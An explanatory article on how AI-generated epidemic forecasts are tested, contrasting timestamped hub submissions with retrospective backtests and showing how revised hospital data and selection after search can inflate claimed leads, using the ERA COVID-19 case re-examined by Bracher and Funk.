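# Testing AI-Generated Forecasts in Real Time: Timestamped Public Submissions and Retrospective Benchmarks

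## Forecasts tested before and after the outcome is known

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) reported in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* that their AI system had written software that beat the United States' reference forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions by 11% over the 2024–25 season. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced almost all of that lead to hospital figures that did not exist on the forecast dates.

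Aygün and colleagues ran their comparison on stored data, after the weeks being forecast were over. Researchers first test most AI-generated forecasts this way. The alternative is to publish each forecast with its date before the outcome is known and score it afterward. Epidemic forecasters in the United States have done this nearly every winter since 2013, and their definitions and routines also work for AI-generated forecasts.

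### What a forecast states

*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* defines an epidemiological forecast roughly as a numerical prediction of a disease outcome in a specified population and period. A warning that the winter will be bad does not meet this definition because nobody could score it.

Suppose that on Wednesday 14 January 2026 a forecaster predicts how many people with laboratory-confirmed flu the hospitals in a state like Alabama will admit in the week ending Saturday 24 January. On the state charts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued in mid-February (CDC, 2026), Alabama's axis for weekly flu admissions runs from 0 to 600. In this invented forecast, the median is 320, the 50% range is 280 to 365 and the 95% range is 200 to 500. The forecaster thinks the count is as likely to be above 320 as below it,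 has a 50% chance of falling between 280 and 365, and has only a 5% chance of falling outside 200 to 500. A forecast that assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes in this way is a *probabilistic forecast*.

Suppose the count is 410. The forecast was too low, and the count fell outside the 50% range but inside the 95% range. One result is little evidence of whether the ranges are reliable. Over many weeks and states, about half the counts should fall inside the 50% ranges and about 95% inside the 95% ranges. The share of counts that falls inside a forecaster's ranges is called *coverage*. If the 95% ranges contain only 70% of the counts, the forecaster is overconfident, and a hospital that staffed its wards by those ranges would run short far more often than it expected.

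In practice, teams state more than two ranges. The US hub for COVID-19 forecasts asks for 23 quantiles. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of not exceeding. The median is the 50% quantile, and the other 22 form the edges of eleven nested ranges, with the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles marking the 95% range. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines all of these into one measure of error, and lower is better.

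The *horizon* is how many weeks ahead a forecast is. The week of submission has horizon zero, so a forecast made on 14 January for the week ending 24 January has a horizon of one week. Even horizon zero involves prediction, because on Wednesday half of the week is still to come and no count for any of it will be available until the following Wednesday. Uncertainty grows quickly with the horizon. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), with data as of 2 December 2026, gives a likely range of 14,200 to 53,300 flu admissions nationwide for the week ending 19 December, a horizon of two weeks, and the top of that range is nearly four times the bottom.

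### Two ways to test it

In a *prospective test*, the forecaster fixes and records each forecast before anyone knows its outcome. The invented forecast of 14 January qualifies if the forecaster recorded it somewhere that shows the date and prevents later edits. Nobody can score it until 28 January, when the first count for the week ending 24 January appears. CDC's forecast for the week ending 19 December 2026 can't be scored yet either, because the first count for that week is due on 23 December.

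Such a record preserves failed forecasts as well as successful ones. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) reports that the flu season peaked nationally in the week ending 27 December 2025, with more than 40,000 hospital admissions. Neither the 50% nor the 95% ranges of the agency's own published forecast captured the late-December rise.

A *retrospective test*, or backtest, applies a forecasting method to past events whose outcomes are already known. Suppose a developer finishes a new program in July 2026. The developer gives it the state's flu counts up to the week ending 10 January, has it forecast the week ending 24 January, and compares the result with the recorded count of 410, which has been known for months. The developer then moves the starting date forward a week at a time and repeats the process, always withholding the later weeks. Specialists call this a rolling test. By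 that evening, the developer has a score for the whole season. The COVID-19 comparison that Bracher and Funk re-examined covered 1,430 combinations of place and week at four horizons each, or about 5,700 forecasts, and a computer can produce that many without anyone having to wait for the outcomes.

Some papers describe retrospective tests as "prospective" or "real-time". *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) uses both terms for forecasts of the autumn 2020 epidemic wave made with GPT-4o mini, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers forecast from 13 successive weeks and used no hospital admissions from after each starting date. They also held government policy at its level on that date, because a forecaster at the time could not have known about the next lockdown. *SpatialEpiBench* (2026), a set of standard tests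 for epidemic forecasting methods, likewise applies "prospectively" to a rolling test on stored data. These are good practices for retrospective testing, but the tests are still retrospective because the researchers chose their methods and settings when the outcomes were already on file.

### Hubs, baselines and ensembles

In epidemic forecasting, *forecast hubs* keep the records that prospective tests need. A hub is a public project that collects forecasts from many teams on one schedule and in one format. The common format matters as much as the schedule because, according to *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, modelling groups used to predict different outcomes and grade themselves by different measures, so officials could hardly tell which model to trust. Nearly two dozen hubs worldwide now run on the shared software that the paper introduces.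 CDC's flu hub, FluSight, has invited forecasts every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when there was little flu to forecast. It received 53 forecasts from 43 groups in the first week of December 2026.

Hubs usually compare models with a *baseline*, a deliberately simple forecast. FluSight's baseline repeats the previous week's number of admissions, with a range of uncertainty around it. This can be hard to beat because, for much of a season, admissions are similar from one week to the next. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23.

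An *ensemble* is a single forecast that combines the forecasts of several models. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the ensemble that CDC builds each week from the submissions of about 30 academic and industry teams. One simple method takes the median of the models' values at each quantile, which limits the effect of any extreme forecast. Ensembles have long ranked among the most accurate forecasts, although they perform poorly when trends change suddenly, as in December 2025. The "reference forecast" that Aygün and colleagues' software beat was the US COVID-19 hub's ensemble. Beating a hub's ensemble is usually much harder than beating its baseline, so a claim that an AI system "outperformed" in a forecasting test means little unless the reader knows which one it beat.

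### Why Wednesday's count is not the last word

The developer in July and the forecaster in January both used the counts up to 10 January, but those counts had probably changed in between. CDC's rules require US hospitals to report each Sunday-to-Saturday week by the end of the following Tuesday. CDC posts a preliminary count on Wednesday and a fuller one on Friday or Saturday. Some hospitals miss the deadline, and others correct their numbers later. In CDC's forecast of 2 December 2026, more than 30 of the 50 states had complete data from fewer than 80% of their hospitals for the most recent week.

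Suppose two large hospitals in the invented state file late for the week ending 10 January. On Wednesday 14 January, CDC publishes a count of 300 admissions for that week. By 11 February, the missing reports have come in, one hospital has corrected a batch of miscoded patients, and the count is 345.

| Week ending | Admissions in the file of 14 January | Admissions in the file of 11 February |
|---|---|---|
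| 3 January | 290 | 290 |
| 10 January | 300 | 345 |
| 17 January | no figure yet | 380 |
| 24 January | no figure yet | 410 |

The change from 300 to 345 is a *data revision*. Each column is a *data vintage*, the dataset as it stood on one date. On 14 January, flu in this state looked nearly flat, up 3% in a week, but in the later file it rose 19%.

A baseline that repeats the last count would have centred on 300 in January and missed the eventual 410 by 110. When run in July on the February file, again with no counts for dates after 10 January, the same baseline centres on 345 and misses by 65. The error is smaller only because the February file includes a number that no forecaster could have had on the day. This is *information leakage*, and it can happen even when a developer withholds every later week.

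The typical size of a revision depends on which counts are included. *National Healthcare Safety Network Respiratory Hospitalizations*, the documentation that Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi forecasting group publishes with its copy of the data, reports that the highest and lowest figures ever posted for a given week differ by a median of 2% and a mean of 5.4%. Most changes come within two months, and they tend to raise the count. Jumps such as 10 to 100 are rare. Bracher and Funk looked only at the newest count available to a COVID-19 forecaster on the day of the forecast, which is the count that short-range forecasts rely on most. They found much larger changes, with that count later moving by more than 10% in about 40% of their combinations of place and week.

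### Two kinds of AI-generated forecast

An *AI-written model* is a forecasting program that an AI system wrote and selected. Aygün and colleagues call their system Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model receives a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule, and writes a program, which the system runs on past data and scores. The system then picks an existing program for the language model to rewrite, favouring those with high scores but leaving some chance for those it has rarely picked. This cycle repeats hundreds of times, and scores levelled off after 300 to 1,000 programs. In the COVID-19 study, the researchers ran a new search for every forecasting period, selected a program based on its scores over the preceding six weeks, and used it to forecast the weeks that followed. The selected program is ordinary software that takes in hospital counts and produces 23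 quantiles for each place and horizon, so the weekly forecast does not require a language model.

The search depends on past data because each rewrite starts from the score of an earlier program. If each score required waiting a week for a new hospital count, 300 consecutive rewrites would take nearly six years. With stored data, the search takes hours or days.

A *language-model forecaster* states the forecast itself. Someone asks the model how probable an event is, often after letting it search for news, and records the answer. Much of this work uses yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but some of it forecasts epidemics. In *EpiEvolve*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model forecast the weekly trend in COVID-19 hospitalisations across five periods with different dominant variants, with stored results of earlier forecasts to draw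 on.

Such a model needs no search over hundreds of programs, so researchers could in principle test it from the first day on questions whose outcomes are still unknown. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call waiting for the outcome the "gold standard" but impractical for evaluating models quickly. The wait is days or weeks for the questions in most live tests, but it can be years for a question about the next US election, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out. A developer who wants to know whether yesterday's change helped will not wait that long. Past questions also let developers test next month's model on exactly the same set as this month's.

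*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) retrospectively tests a language model's forecasts on questions from the prediction market Polymarket that have already been settled. For each question, the researchers choose a past date and let the model read only Reddit posts from before then. They compare the model's probability with the outcome and with the market's price on the chosen date. This design guards against the risk that the model has already read about the outcome in its training data or in a search result, which an ordinary flu-forecasting program does not face.

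Live testing is also laborious. FluSight's last season ran from 22 November 2025 to 20 May 2026, about six months of weekly deadlines. CDC excluded ten models from the final evaluation, although they had contributed to its ensemble, because they had submitted fewer than 75% of the required forecasts. A team that completes the season gets evidence about one winter, whereas a retrospective test can cover several winters in an afternoon. Some AI developers have nonetheless gone on to test their models live. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written models in real time throughout the 2025–26 season for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The Google flu entry is again among the 53 forecasts that CDC received in the first week of December 2026.

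## Why a forecast fixed in advance is stronger evidence

Suppose two programs finish the 2025–26 flu season with the same score, 10% better than the hub's ensemble. The team behind program A submitted its forecasts every Wednesday from November to May. The developer of program B wrote it in July 2026 and ran it over the same weeks on stored data. Program A's score is better evidence of skill, because the dates on its forecasts rule out some of the ways a mediocre program can score well.

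### What a verified date rules out

A program can score well by using information about the outcomes. The forecast that program A's team recorded on 14 January for the week ending 24 January cannot have used that week's count or later corrections to earlier weeks, because neither existed yet. If a language model made its forecast on that date, the outcome cannot have been in its training data or search results. Nobody has to read any code to be sure of this, whereas for program B someone would have to check every input.

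A developer can also choose a program because it did well on the weeks used to test it. Program A's team may have changed its program several times during the winter, but each forecast still came from a version chosen before that week's outcome. Program B's developer made every choice in July. Even a careful developer who acts in good faith and withholds the later weeks from the program knows from living through the winter that admissions rose sharply in late December. That knowledge can influence how far the program lets a rise continue, which past seasons it learns from, and when the developer decides it is finished.

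Timestamping forecasts does not stop a forecaster from reporting only the successes. Someone could lodge twenty sealed forecasts with a timestamping service in January, each from a different model, and open only the best one in May. The timestamps would be genuine, but the forecaster would have chosen which forecast to reveal after seeing the outcome. Publishing every submission, as hubs do, protects against this because readers can also see the nineteen failures.

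Even a forecast fixed in advance can score well by luck, and some forecasters can gamble to make a top score more likely. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who thinks the next US presidential election is a coin toss and has to answer many questions about American politics in 2025. If the forecaster picks one winner and answers every question on that assumption, they have a 50% chance of an excellent score, and so a better chance of ranking first than if they gave their honest probabilities.

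### The arithmetic of selection

Choosing a model after seeing the results can give it a large lead even if it is no more skilled than the others. Suppose a developer has 200 equally good forecasting models, and chance varies their scores over one past season with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A model picked blindly will, on average, show no lead, but the developer picks the one that scored best.

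The size of the lead depends on how far the highest of N random draws from a bell curve tends to lie above the middle. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of automated trading strategies, uses a standard approximation that David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado published in 2014:

expected best ≈ (1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here z(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of the bell curve lies, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For 200 models, the two z values are 2.58 and 2.90, which give a result of 2.77 standard deviations. If each standard deviation is worth 5 points, the best model looks about 14% better than average, but its expected lead next season is zero.

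Real models are more alike than this because they learn from the same hospital counts and tend to miss the same sudden rises. If their scores have a correlation of 0.9, they share 90% of the chance variance, and only the remaining 10% affects which model comes first. The standard deviation of that remaining part is 5 × √0.1, or about 1.6 points, so the best of 200 models looks about 4% better than average.

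| Equally good models tried | Apparent lead of the best, independent scores | Apparent lead of the best, scores correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 8% | 2% |
| 200 | 14% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 17% | 5% |

A 4% lead is still large enough to mislead in a field where good models differ from an ensemble by only a few percent. The same arithmetic applies to a live hub when readers pick out the winner afterward. If FluSight's 53 current entries were equally good and independent, the one that finished first in May would be about 11% ahead of the average by luck alone. A dated record is therefore stronger evidence for a model that someone named before the season than for one picked out because it won.

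Finance has dealt with this problem longer than epidemiology has. Investors judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, its average return divided by the variability of its returns, and a developer can try hundreds of strategies on the same price history. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* draws on a ledger of everything its researchers tried, 545 trials in all. The paper calculates that, over 139 days of test data, the best of 545 worthless strategies would be expected to reach a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26. None of the paper's own strategies came near that ratio.

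*VST* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that search for investments, reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios. The paper warns that the breadth of the search inflates this figure, and that testing the chosen 20 on later data does not remove the inflation.

### Why automated search raises the stakes

A human team might try a few dozen models before a season, while Aygün and colleagues had ERA write 2,000 candidate programs in each reported search for a COVID-19 model. In the table, going from 200 models to 2,000 adds only about three points to the lead, or one if the scores are highly correlated, so the number of models alone is not the main danger. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) gives the general rule that, for a finite set of candidates, the gap between the winner's apparent and real performance grows only with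 the square root of the logarithm of their number. The gap shrinks much faster as test data increases.

Automated searches often have little test data for each choice. ERA scored its COVID-19 programs on six weeks at a time. If the weeks were independent, a score that chance moves by 5 points over a 26-week season would move by about 10 points over six weeks, and every lead in the table would double.

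A search also differs from 200 separate attempts because it keeps rewriting the programs that scored well, including those that were just lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect by having language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of test items. The researchers then scored the results on 600 items not used for selection. In a preregistered experiment with 16 selection items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the other 600. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the proposed rewrites were real improvements, depending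 on the setting, so the loops had many chances to accept a harmful change that happened to score well.

Some evidence suggests that good design can control the problem. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, built an AI agent that enters past data-science competitions. They set aside a tenth of the labelled data to guide the search and a separate tenth for the final choice, and hid the answers from the agent. Earlier agents had often got worse the longer they searched, but this one still improved between 24 and 72 hours, from an average standing of 81.5% on the competition leaderboards to 83.1%. The researchers concluded that noisy scoring, not memorised answers, had caused the earlier decline. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that research agents that reuse one validation set could in principle overfit to it badly, and asks why they overfit so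 little in practice.

The remedy in all of this work is to keep some data out of the search. *Kernel Autoresearch* shows that if the search never uses the final test data, the guarantee depends on how many finalists the developer compares on those data, not on how many thousands of programs the search wrote to find them. Aygün and colleagues also kept the test data out of the search in their main comparison, so selection by the search does not explain the 11% lead that Bracher and Funk traced to revised data.

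Such a reserve is hard to maintain with epidemic data because there are only a few comparable seasons and neighbouring weeks resemble each other. In another part of their study, Aygün and colleagues combined eight existing forecasting methods in pairs to make 28 hybrids, and scored those on three held-out weeks in April 2025. The paper's count of 14 AI-written models that beat CDC's ensemble comes from this part. Three weeks is a short test, and if a group of models were exactly as good as the ensemble, about half would beat it by chance.

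### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it matters if a hypothesis comes before or after the evidence for it. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) gives the usual modern definitions. A hypothesis *accommodates* data if someone designed it to fit them, and *predicts* data if it fits them without having been designed to. These definitions depend on how the data were used, not on when they became known. So Einstein's general relativity predicted an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, because Einstein did not use it to build the theory.

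One side holds that a successful prediction made in advance counts for more. William Whewell argued in the 1840s that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Karl Popper counted only the success of risky predictions, those people would not have expected without the theory. A theory that its supporters can adjust after every surprise is never at risk of failing. Popper thought that even a successful risky prediction showed only that the theory had survived a test, not that it was probable.

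The philosopher Patrick Maher illustrates the advantage of a forecast fixed in advance with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down predictions for all 100 tosses before the first one, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Almost everyone would trust the second person about the hundredth toss. Maher explains that the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is one in 2⁹⁹, so the second person is far more likely to have some reliable method.

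The explanation assumes that nobody selected this person from a large group. If 1,000 people each guess ten tosses, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%. Anyone who meets only that person has learned very little about whether they will guess the eleventh toss correctly.

Others hold that timing matters only as a sign that a hypothesis has independent support. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have independent reasons for it, and that those reasons make it more credible. A correct guess made without such reasons is no more credible for having come before the data.

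Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the difference to *overfitting*, which means fitting the accidents of one dataset along with its real pattern. They imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds a theory on all of it. If both propose the same theory, Penny's success gives no reason to trust it more when she proposes it than when Annie does. The same is true if an observer can compare the theories directly, for instance with a score that Hirotugu Akaike devised in the 1970s, which is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. Penny has an advantage only when the observer does not know what the theories are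 or how the scientists built them, because her success is then evidence that she did not overfit.

Outsiders who read Program B's code would still struggle to judge how much it overfits. The parameters of a curve are easy to count, but an AI-written program contains hundreds of choices that the search kept because they scored well, and there is no agreed way to turn those choices into a single penalty to subtract from the program's score. A prediction record like Penny's therefore usually counts as evidence for outsiders judging such programs.

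Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, replaces novelty with *severity*. On this view, data are good evidence for a hypothesis if they fit it and would very probably have fit less well if it were false. Mayo argues that novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for good evidence. A dent in her 1976 Camaro persuaded her. She looked for a car near the scene whose tail fin matched the dent, and police had its driver reverse into her car again. The fin fitted, and it had silver paint chips on it. The dent was excellent evidence against the driver even though she had used it to find him. By contrast, a forecast dated in January that flu admissions will be lower in June is novel and will almost certainly come true, but it is no evidence of skill.

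Suppose the 200 models are all equally good, their scores are independent, and one finishes the season 14% ahead of the average. If the developer had named that model in advance, a lead at least that large would occur by chance in about 0.25% of seasons. If the developer picked the best of the 200 afterward, it would occur in about 40% of seasons. The score is therefore a severe test of the model only if the developer named it in advance.

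The philosopher Roger White argues that prediction keeps some extra value even for a well-informed observer. As the Encyclopedia describes his argument, a correct prediction is evidence that the theorist's methods aim reliably at the truth, and even experts cannot fully inspect how reliable their own methods are. The same seems true of an automated search, whose developers can read the program it selected without knowing how often it selects good ones.

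Dellsén argues that data collected before a hypothesis was proposed have an advantage, because they are unlikely to have been faked to support it, whereas a scientist who has staked a reputation on a prediction has a motive to tamper with the results. This concern matters little for hospital forecasts, because hospitals rather than forecasters report the counts. It would matter more if forecasters collected the outcomes themselves.

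### What outsiders can check

Hitchcock and Sober's account and Mayo's both imply that a retrospective test free of leakage and selection would be as good as a live one. If program B's developer had used only the data that existed on each Wednesday, and had chosen the program without any influence from the outcomes, B's 10% would deserve the same weight as A's. But the developer would have difficulty proving to someone else that both conditions were met.

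Statisticians can correct for selection if they know what the developer tried. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes Halbert White's "Reality Check" of 2000, which tests whether the best strategy beats the best result that chance would produce across all the strategies examined. *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (2019) lists factors that determine the size of the bias, including the length of the history, the number of strategies and the correlation among them. A paper that presents only the winning program gives readers none of these. A complete log of an automated search would help a great deal, and is easier to keep than a record of a human team's discarded ideas. But a log cannot rule out that the developer ran an earlier search, looked at the results and started again with better instructions.

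The ERA case shows how much work an outside check takes. Aygün and colleagues called their retrospective study rigorous, mentioned that they had ignored possible revisions to the data, and argued in a supplement that their lead was not a statistical artefact. To show otherwise, Bracher and Funk had to obtain the team's forecasts and compare them with archived versions of the hospital data. The check depended on the researchers' cooperation and an archive of the old data, neither of which is needed to establish that a forecast in a public hub preceded its outcome.

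A forecast is also easier to fix in advance than most scientific plans. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, argues that publishing a study plan beforehand does not help readers judge severity, in Mayo's sense, if researchers may depart from the plan when the data seem to require it, because nobody can say how many departures would occur or how often they would lead to false findings. A hub submission is 23 numbers for each place and week, which leaves no room for departures in the forecast itself, though forecasters can still argue afterward about how to score it.

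### What real-time testing costs

The main drawback of fixing forecasts in advance is the wait for outcomes. By the time a season ends, the developer may well have replaced the language model that made the forecasts, which can make the result obsolete.

One winter also provides less evidence than its roughly 1,300 state-weeks (26 weeks in some 50 states) might suggest, because most of them belong to a single national wave. A model that suits a winter with an early, steep peak may do poorly in a mild one. Bracher and Funk note that the relative performance of forecasting models can change markedly over time, and a team would need many years of live forecasts to average out these changes.

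Rare events are even harder to test live. The organisers of a live test that began after 2020 have probably learned nothing from it about how a model would behave in the first weeks of a pandemic. A retrospective test can include the spring of 2020 or the 2009 flu pandemic, but the developer must then deal with the fact that everyone now knows how those episodes went.

Finally, no one can rerun a live season to compare design choices. Aygün and colleagues compared ERA's method of rewriting good programs with simply having a language model write 128 programs and keeping the best. They ran each method three times with each of five language models on a flu forecasting task, and ERA's method won with all five. Testing those 30 runs live would have required 30 parallel entries for a whole winter, and any new variant devised in February would have had to wait until the next November. The retrospective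 comparison is still informative because any leak in the data was available to both methods and is less likely to have favoured one of them. The same leak would ruin a comparison with human teams who forecast in real time.

This suggests using the two kinds of test for different purposes. Retrospective tests are the right tool for building a model, comparing versions of it and finding out how it handles unusual episodes. A developer can run thousands of them without harm, as long as nobody treats the best version's score as a measure of its skill. A claim that the finished model forecasts better than a hub's ensemble needs a live test, with one named entry and a public record of every week's forecasts. When the season ends, those dated forecasts join the hub's archive, and next year's developers can compare their own models against them in retrospective tests.

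## Checking a retrospective result for revised data

Bracher and Funk re-examined the COVID-19 forecasts that Aygün and colleagues made with ERA. Most of their checks needed only the forecasts and an archive of old counts, so readers can apply them to other retrospective claims.

### The test that ERA won

ERA arranges its programs in a tree. The language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in this study) makes each new program by rewriting an existing one, which becomes its parent in the tree. ERA gives a rarely picked program a bonus that shrinks each time the search rewrites that program or one of its descendants. ERA never discards a program, so it can return to an old branch when a newer one stops improving.

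For the COVID-19 task, a program's score was its WIS on past hospital admissions. The programs had only each state's population and CDC's weekly admissions for each state since August 2020. Aygün and colleagues used the same file for the whole 2024–25 season, with the admissions as they stood on 1 May 2025. They divided the season into 14 overlapping stretches and searched for a new program for each. The first search scored its programs on forecasts dated 5 October to 9 November 2024, and the best program then forecast the three weeks from 16 November.

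Aygün and colleagues joined the selected programs' forecasts into one record called Google Retrospective. It covers 52 places (the states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico) at four horizons. Its mean WIS was 25.9, against 29.1 for the hub ensemble. WIS has the same units as the counts, so these scores are roughly equivalent to average misses of 26 and 29 admissions. Dividing 25.9 by 29.1 gives a relative WIS of 0.89, which is the 11% lead.

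The researchers described the task as forecasting from "lagged and noisy real-time data", but wrote in their methods section that they were "ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". Readers who found that sentence knew there might be a leak, but not whether it accounted for a fraction of a percent or the whole lead.

### Signs of a leak in the forecasts

The simplest check is to plot the preliminary counts, the final counts, the program's forecast and an ensemble of live forecasts on one chart. In the invented state, where the newest count later rose from 300 to 345, the ensemble would probably start a little above 300. If the program's forecast for the same date starts near 360, the program may have had the revised count.

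Bracher and Funk drew this chart for the nine combinations of place and week in which the newest count was later revised by the most admissions. The ensemble's forecasts followed the preliminary counts, which were badly wrong, while Google Retrospective had the corrected ones. The mean WIS for these nine cases was 189 for the ensemble and 88 for Google Retrospective, a total difference of about 900 points. ERA's lead of 3.2 points per case adds up to about 4,600 over all 1,430 cases, so these nine cases, 0.6% of the total, account for about 20% of the lead.

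A reader can sometimes see the problem without archived counts. In the charts in Aygün and colleagues' supplement, the ensemble's forecasts for Washington DC and Puerto Rico repeatedly start some distance from the last count before them. Experienced teams are unlikely to have ignored the latest count so often, and it is more likely that they had a different count.

Looking at each week's score separately also helps. Hospital reports are especially unreliable over the holidays, and ERA's largest gain came in the forecasts dated 28 December 2024, which teams made in Christmas week. The ensemble's mean WIS for that date was 73 and Google Retrospective's was 49. That week, one of about 27, accounted for 28% of the season's lead. The lead would still be about 9% without it, so that week alone does not explain the result.

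### Sorting the cases by size of revision

Bracher and Funk then measured the effect over the whole season. For each state-week, they calculated how much the newest count available to forecasters that day later changed. They sorted the state-weeks by the size of this change into five roughly equal groups and compared the two sets of forecasts within each group.

| Later change in the newest count | Share of state-weeks | ERA's relative WIS against the hub ensemble | Relative WIS for this row and all rows above |
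|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 25% to 380% | 18% | 0.69 | 0.89 |

ERA's forecasts were 31% better than the ensemble's where the newest count changed by more than a quarter. They were no better where it barely changed, which meant both had nearly the same information about the present.

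The middle rows are harder to interpret. ERA led by 8% where the count changed by only 1% to 5%, which seems a large gain from such a small correction to one number. The rows are sorted only by the change in the newest count, so older counts in those state-weeks may have changed too. ERA's programs may also have had some real skill there. The most heavily revised group supplied only about half of the overall lead. Adding it moves the overall ratio from 0.93 to 0.89, which implies that it holds about a sixth of the ensemble's total error. ERA's 31% lead on that sixth accounts for about 5 of the 11 percentage points.

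Sorting by percentage treats a change from 2 admissions to 4 like a change from 200 to 400, though the second affects a mean WIS far more. Bracher and Funk therefore sorted the state-weeks again by how many admissions the correction added or removed. Where the newest count changed by at most one admission, ERA's relative WIS was 1.01, slightly worse than the ensemble's. Where it changed by more than 25, ERA's relative WIS was 0.81. In the 61% of state-weeks with a change of ten admissions or fewer, ERA led by 2% overall, and by a similar calculation those state-weeks accounted for at most about a tenth of its total lead.

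### Were the revised weeks simply harder?

In both sorts, ERA gained most where hospitals revised most, but the revisions may not have caused the gain. Large revisions are common around holidays, when admissions can also rise or fall quickly, and ensembles forecast poorly when trends change suddenly. If ERA's programs were better at forecasting sudden changes, they would have gained most in those weeks too. The tie in the least revised group does not rule this out, because many of those state-weeks may have been quiet, and every competent forecast scores about the same in quiet weeks.

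There are good reasons to doubt this explanation, though. ERA's programs used the 1 May file for both training and forecasting, so they had little chance to learn the typical errors in preliminary counts. In the nine most revised cases, the ensemble's error began with a wrong figure for the present. A forecaster that was good at predicting sudden changes would also have had trouble if it had started from the same figure.

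Two further comparisons could help test whether ERA's lead came from a leak of revised data. A wrong starting count should matter most, relative to a forecast's usual error, at horizon zero, because ordinary uncertainty about the epidemic grows over the following weeks. A lead that came from a leak should therefore shrink as the horizon lengthens, whereas one that came from anticipating turns in the epidemic would more likely grow. Researchers could also compare equally hard weeks, for example by taking only the state-weeks in which final admissions rose by 20% to 30% and checking whether ERA still led where the newest count was hardly revised. Bracher and Funk do not report either comparison, but the forecasts and their analysis code are public.

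The same programs could be scored on data vintages, forecasting each week from the counts available that Wednesday. Their lead would disappear if it came from the revised data. If they still beat the ensemble in the heavily revised weeks, those weeks were harder and the programs were better at them. Bracher and Funk worked from finished forecasts and did not run this test. Aygün and colleagues have published their best programs and a reference version of ERA. A COVID-19 program took about 1.2 minutes to run during the search, so computing time is not much of an obstacle.

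Aygün and colleagues attributed the lead to skill. Under charts of five places in their supplement, they wrote that the improvements were "driven by superior predictive accuracy across diverse temporal regimes, rather than statistical artifacts". The charts show Google Retrospective's forecasts closer to the outcomes than the ensemble's, but a program given corrected counts would look better on them even if it had no skill.

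The lead was also less steady than that sentence suggests. For the three forecast dates from 5 to 19 April 2025, the supplement gives a mean WIS of 14.39 for Google Retrospective and 12.85 for the ensemble, so ERA's forecasts were 12% worse. By 1 May, hospitals had had only a few weeks to correct the April counts, so any leak from revised data should have been smaller than in midwinter. The worse April result fits Bracher and Funk's explanation, but it is weak evidence because it covers only three quiet weeks.

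Bracher and Funk say they will link any reply from Aygün and colleagues, but their August 2026 version links none. They also say the case casts no doubt on ERA as a method, since a substantially changed version did well when Martinson and colleagues entered it live in 2025–26.

### Rebuilding the data of each Wednesday

A developer who wants to avoid the problem, or a reviewer who suspects it, can repeat the test with the data that forecasters really had:

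1. Fix the moment of each forecast, such as the hub's Wednesday deadline, and fetch the data file as it stood then. Friday's fuller file is too late.
2. Use the whole file from that date, because hospitals also correct older weeks. Do the same for every other input that changes over time.
3. Check the file against something the hub recorded that day. FluSight's baseline repeats the previous week's count, so the median of its archived forecast should match the newest count in the rebuilt file.
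4. Run the unchanged program on each file in turn and store its forecasts.
5. Score these forecasts, the original retrospective ones and the ensemble's against the same final counts.

Suppose lower scores are better, the ensemble scores 29, and the program scores 26 on final data but 28.5 on the rebuilt files. The program's real lead is then 0.5 points, and the other 2.5 points of its 3-point lead on final data came from leaked revisions.

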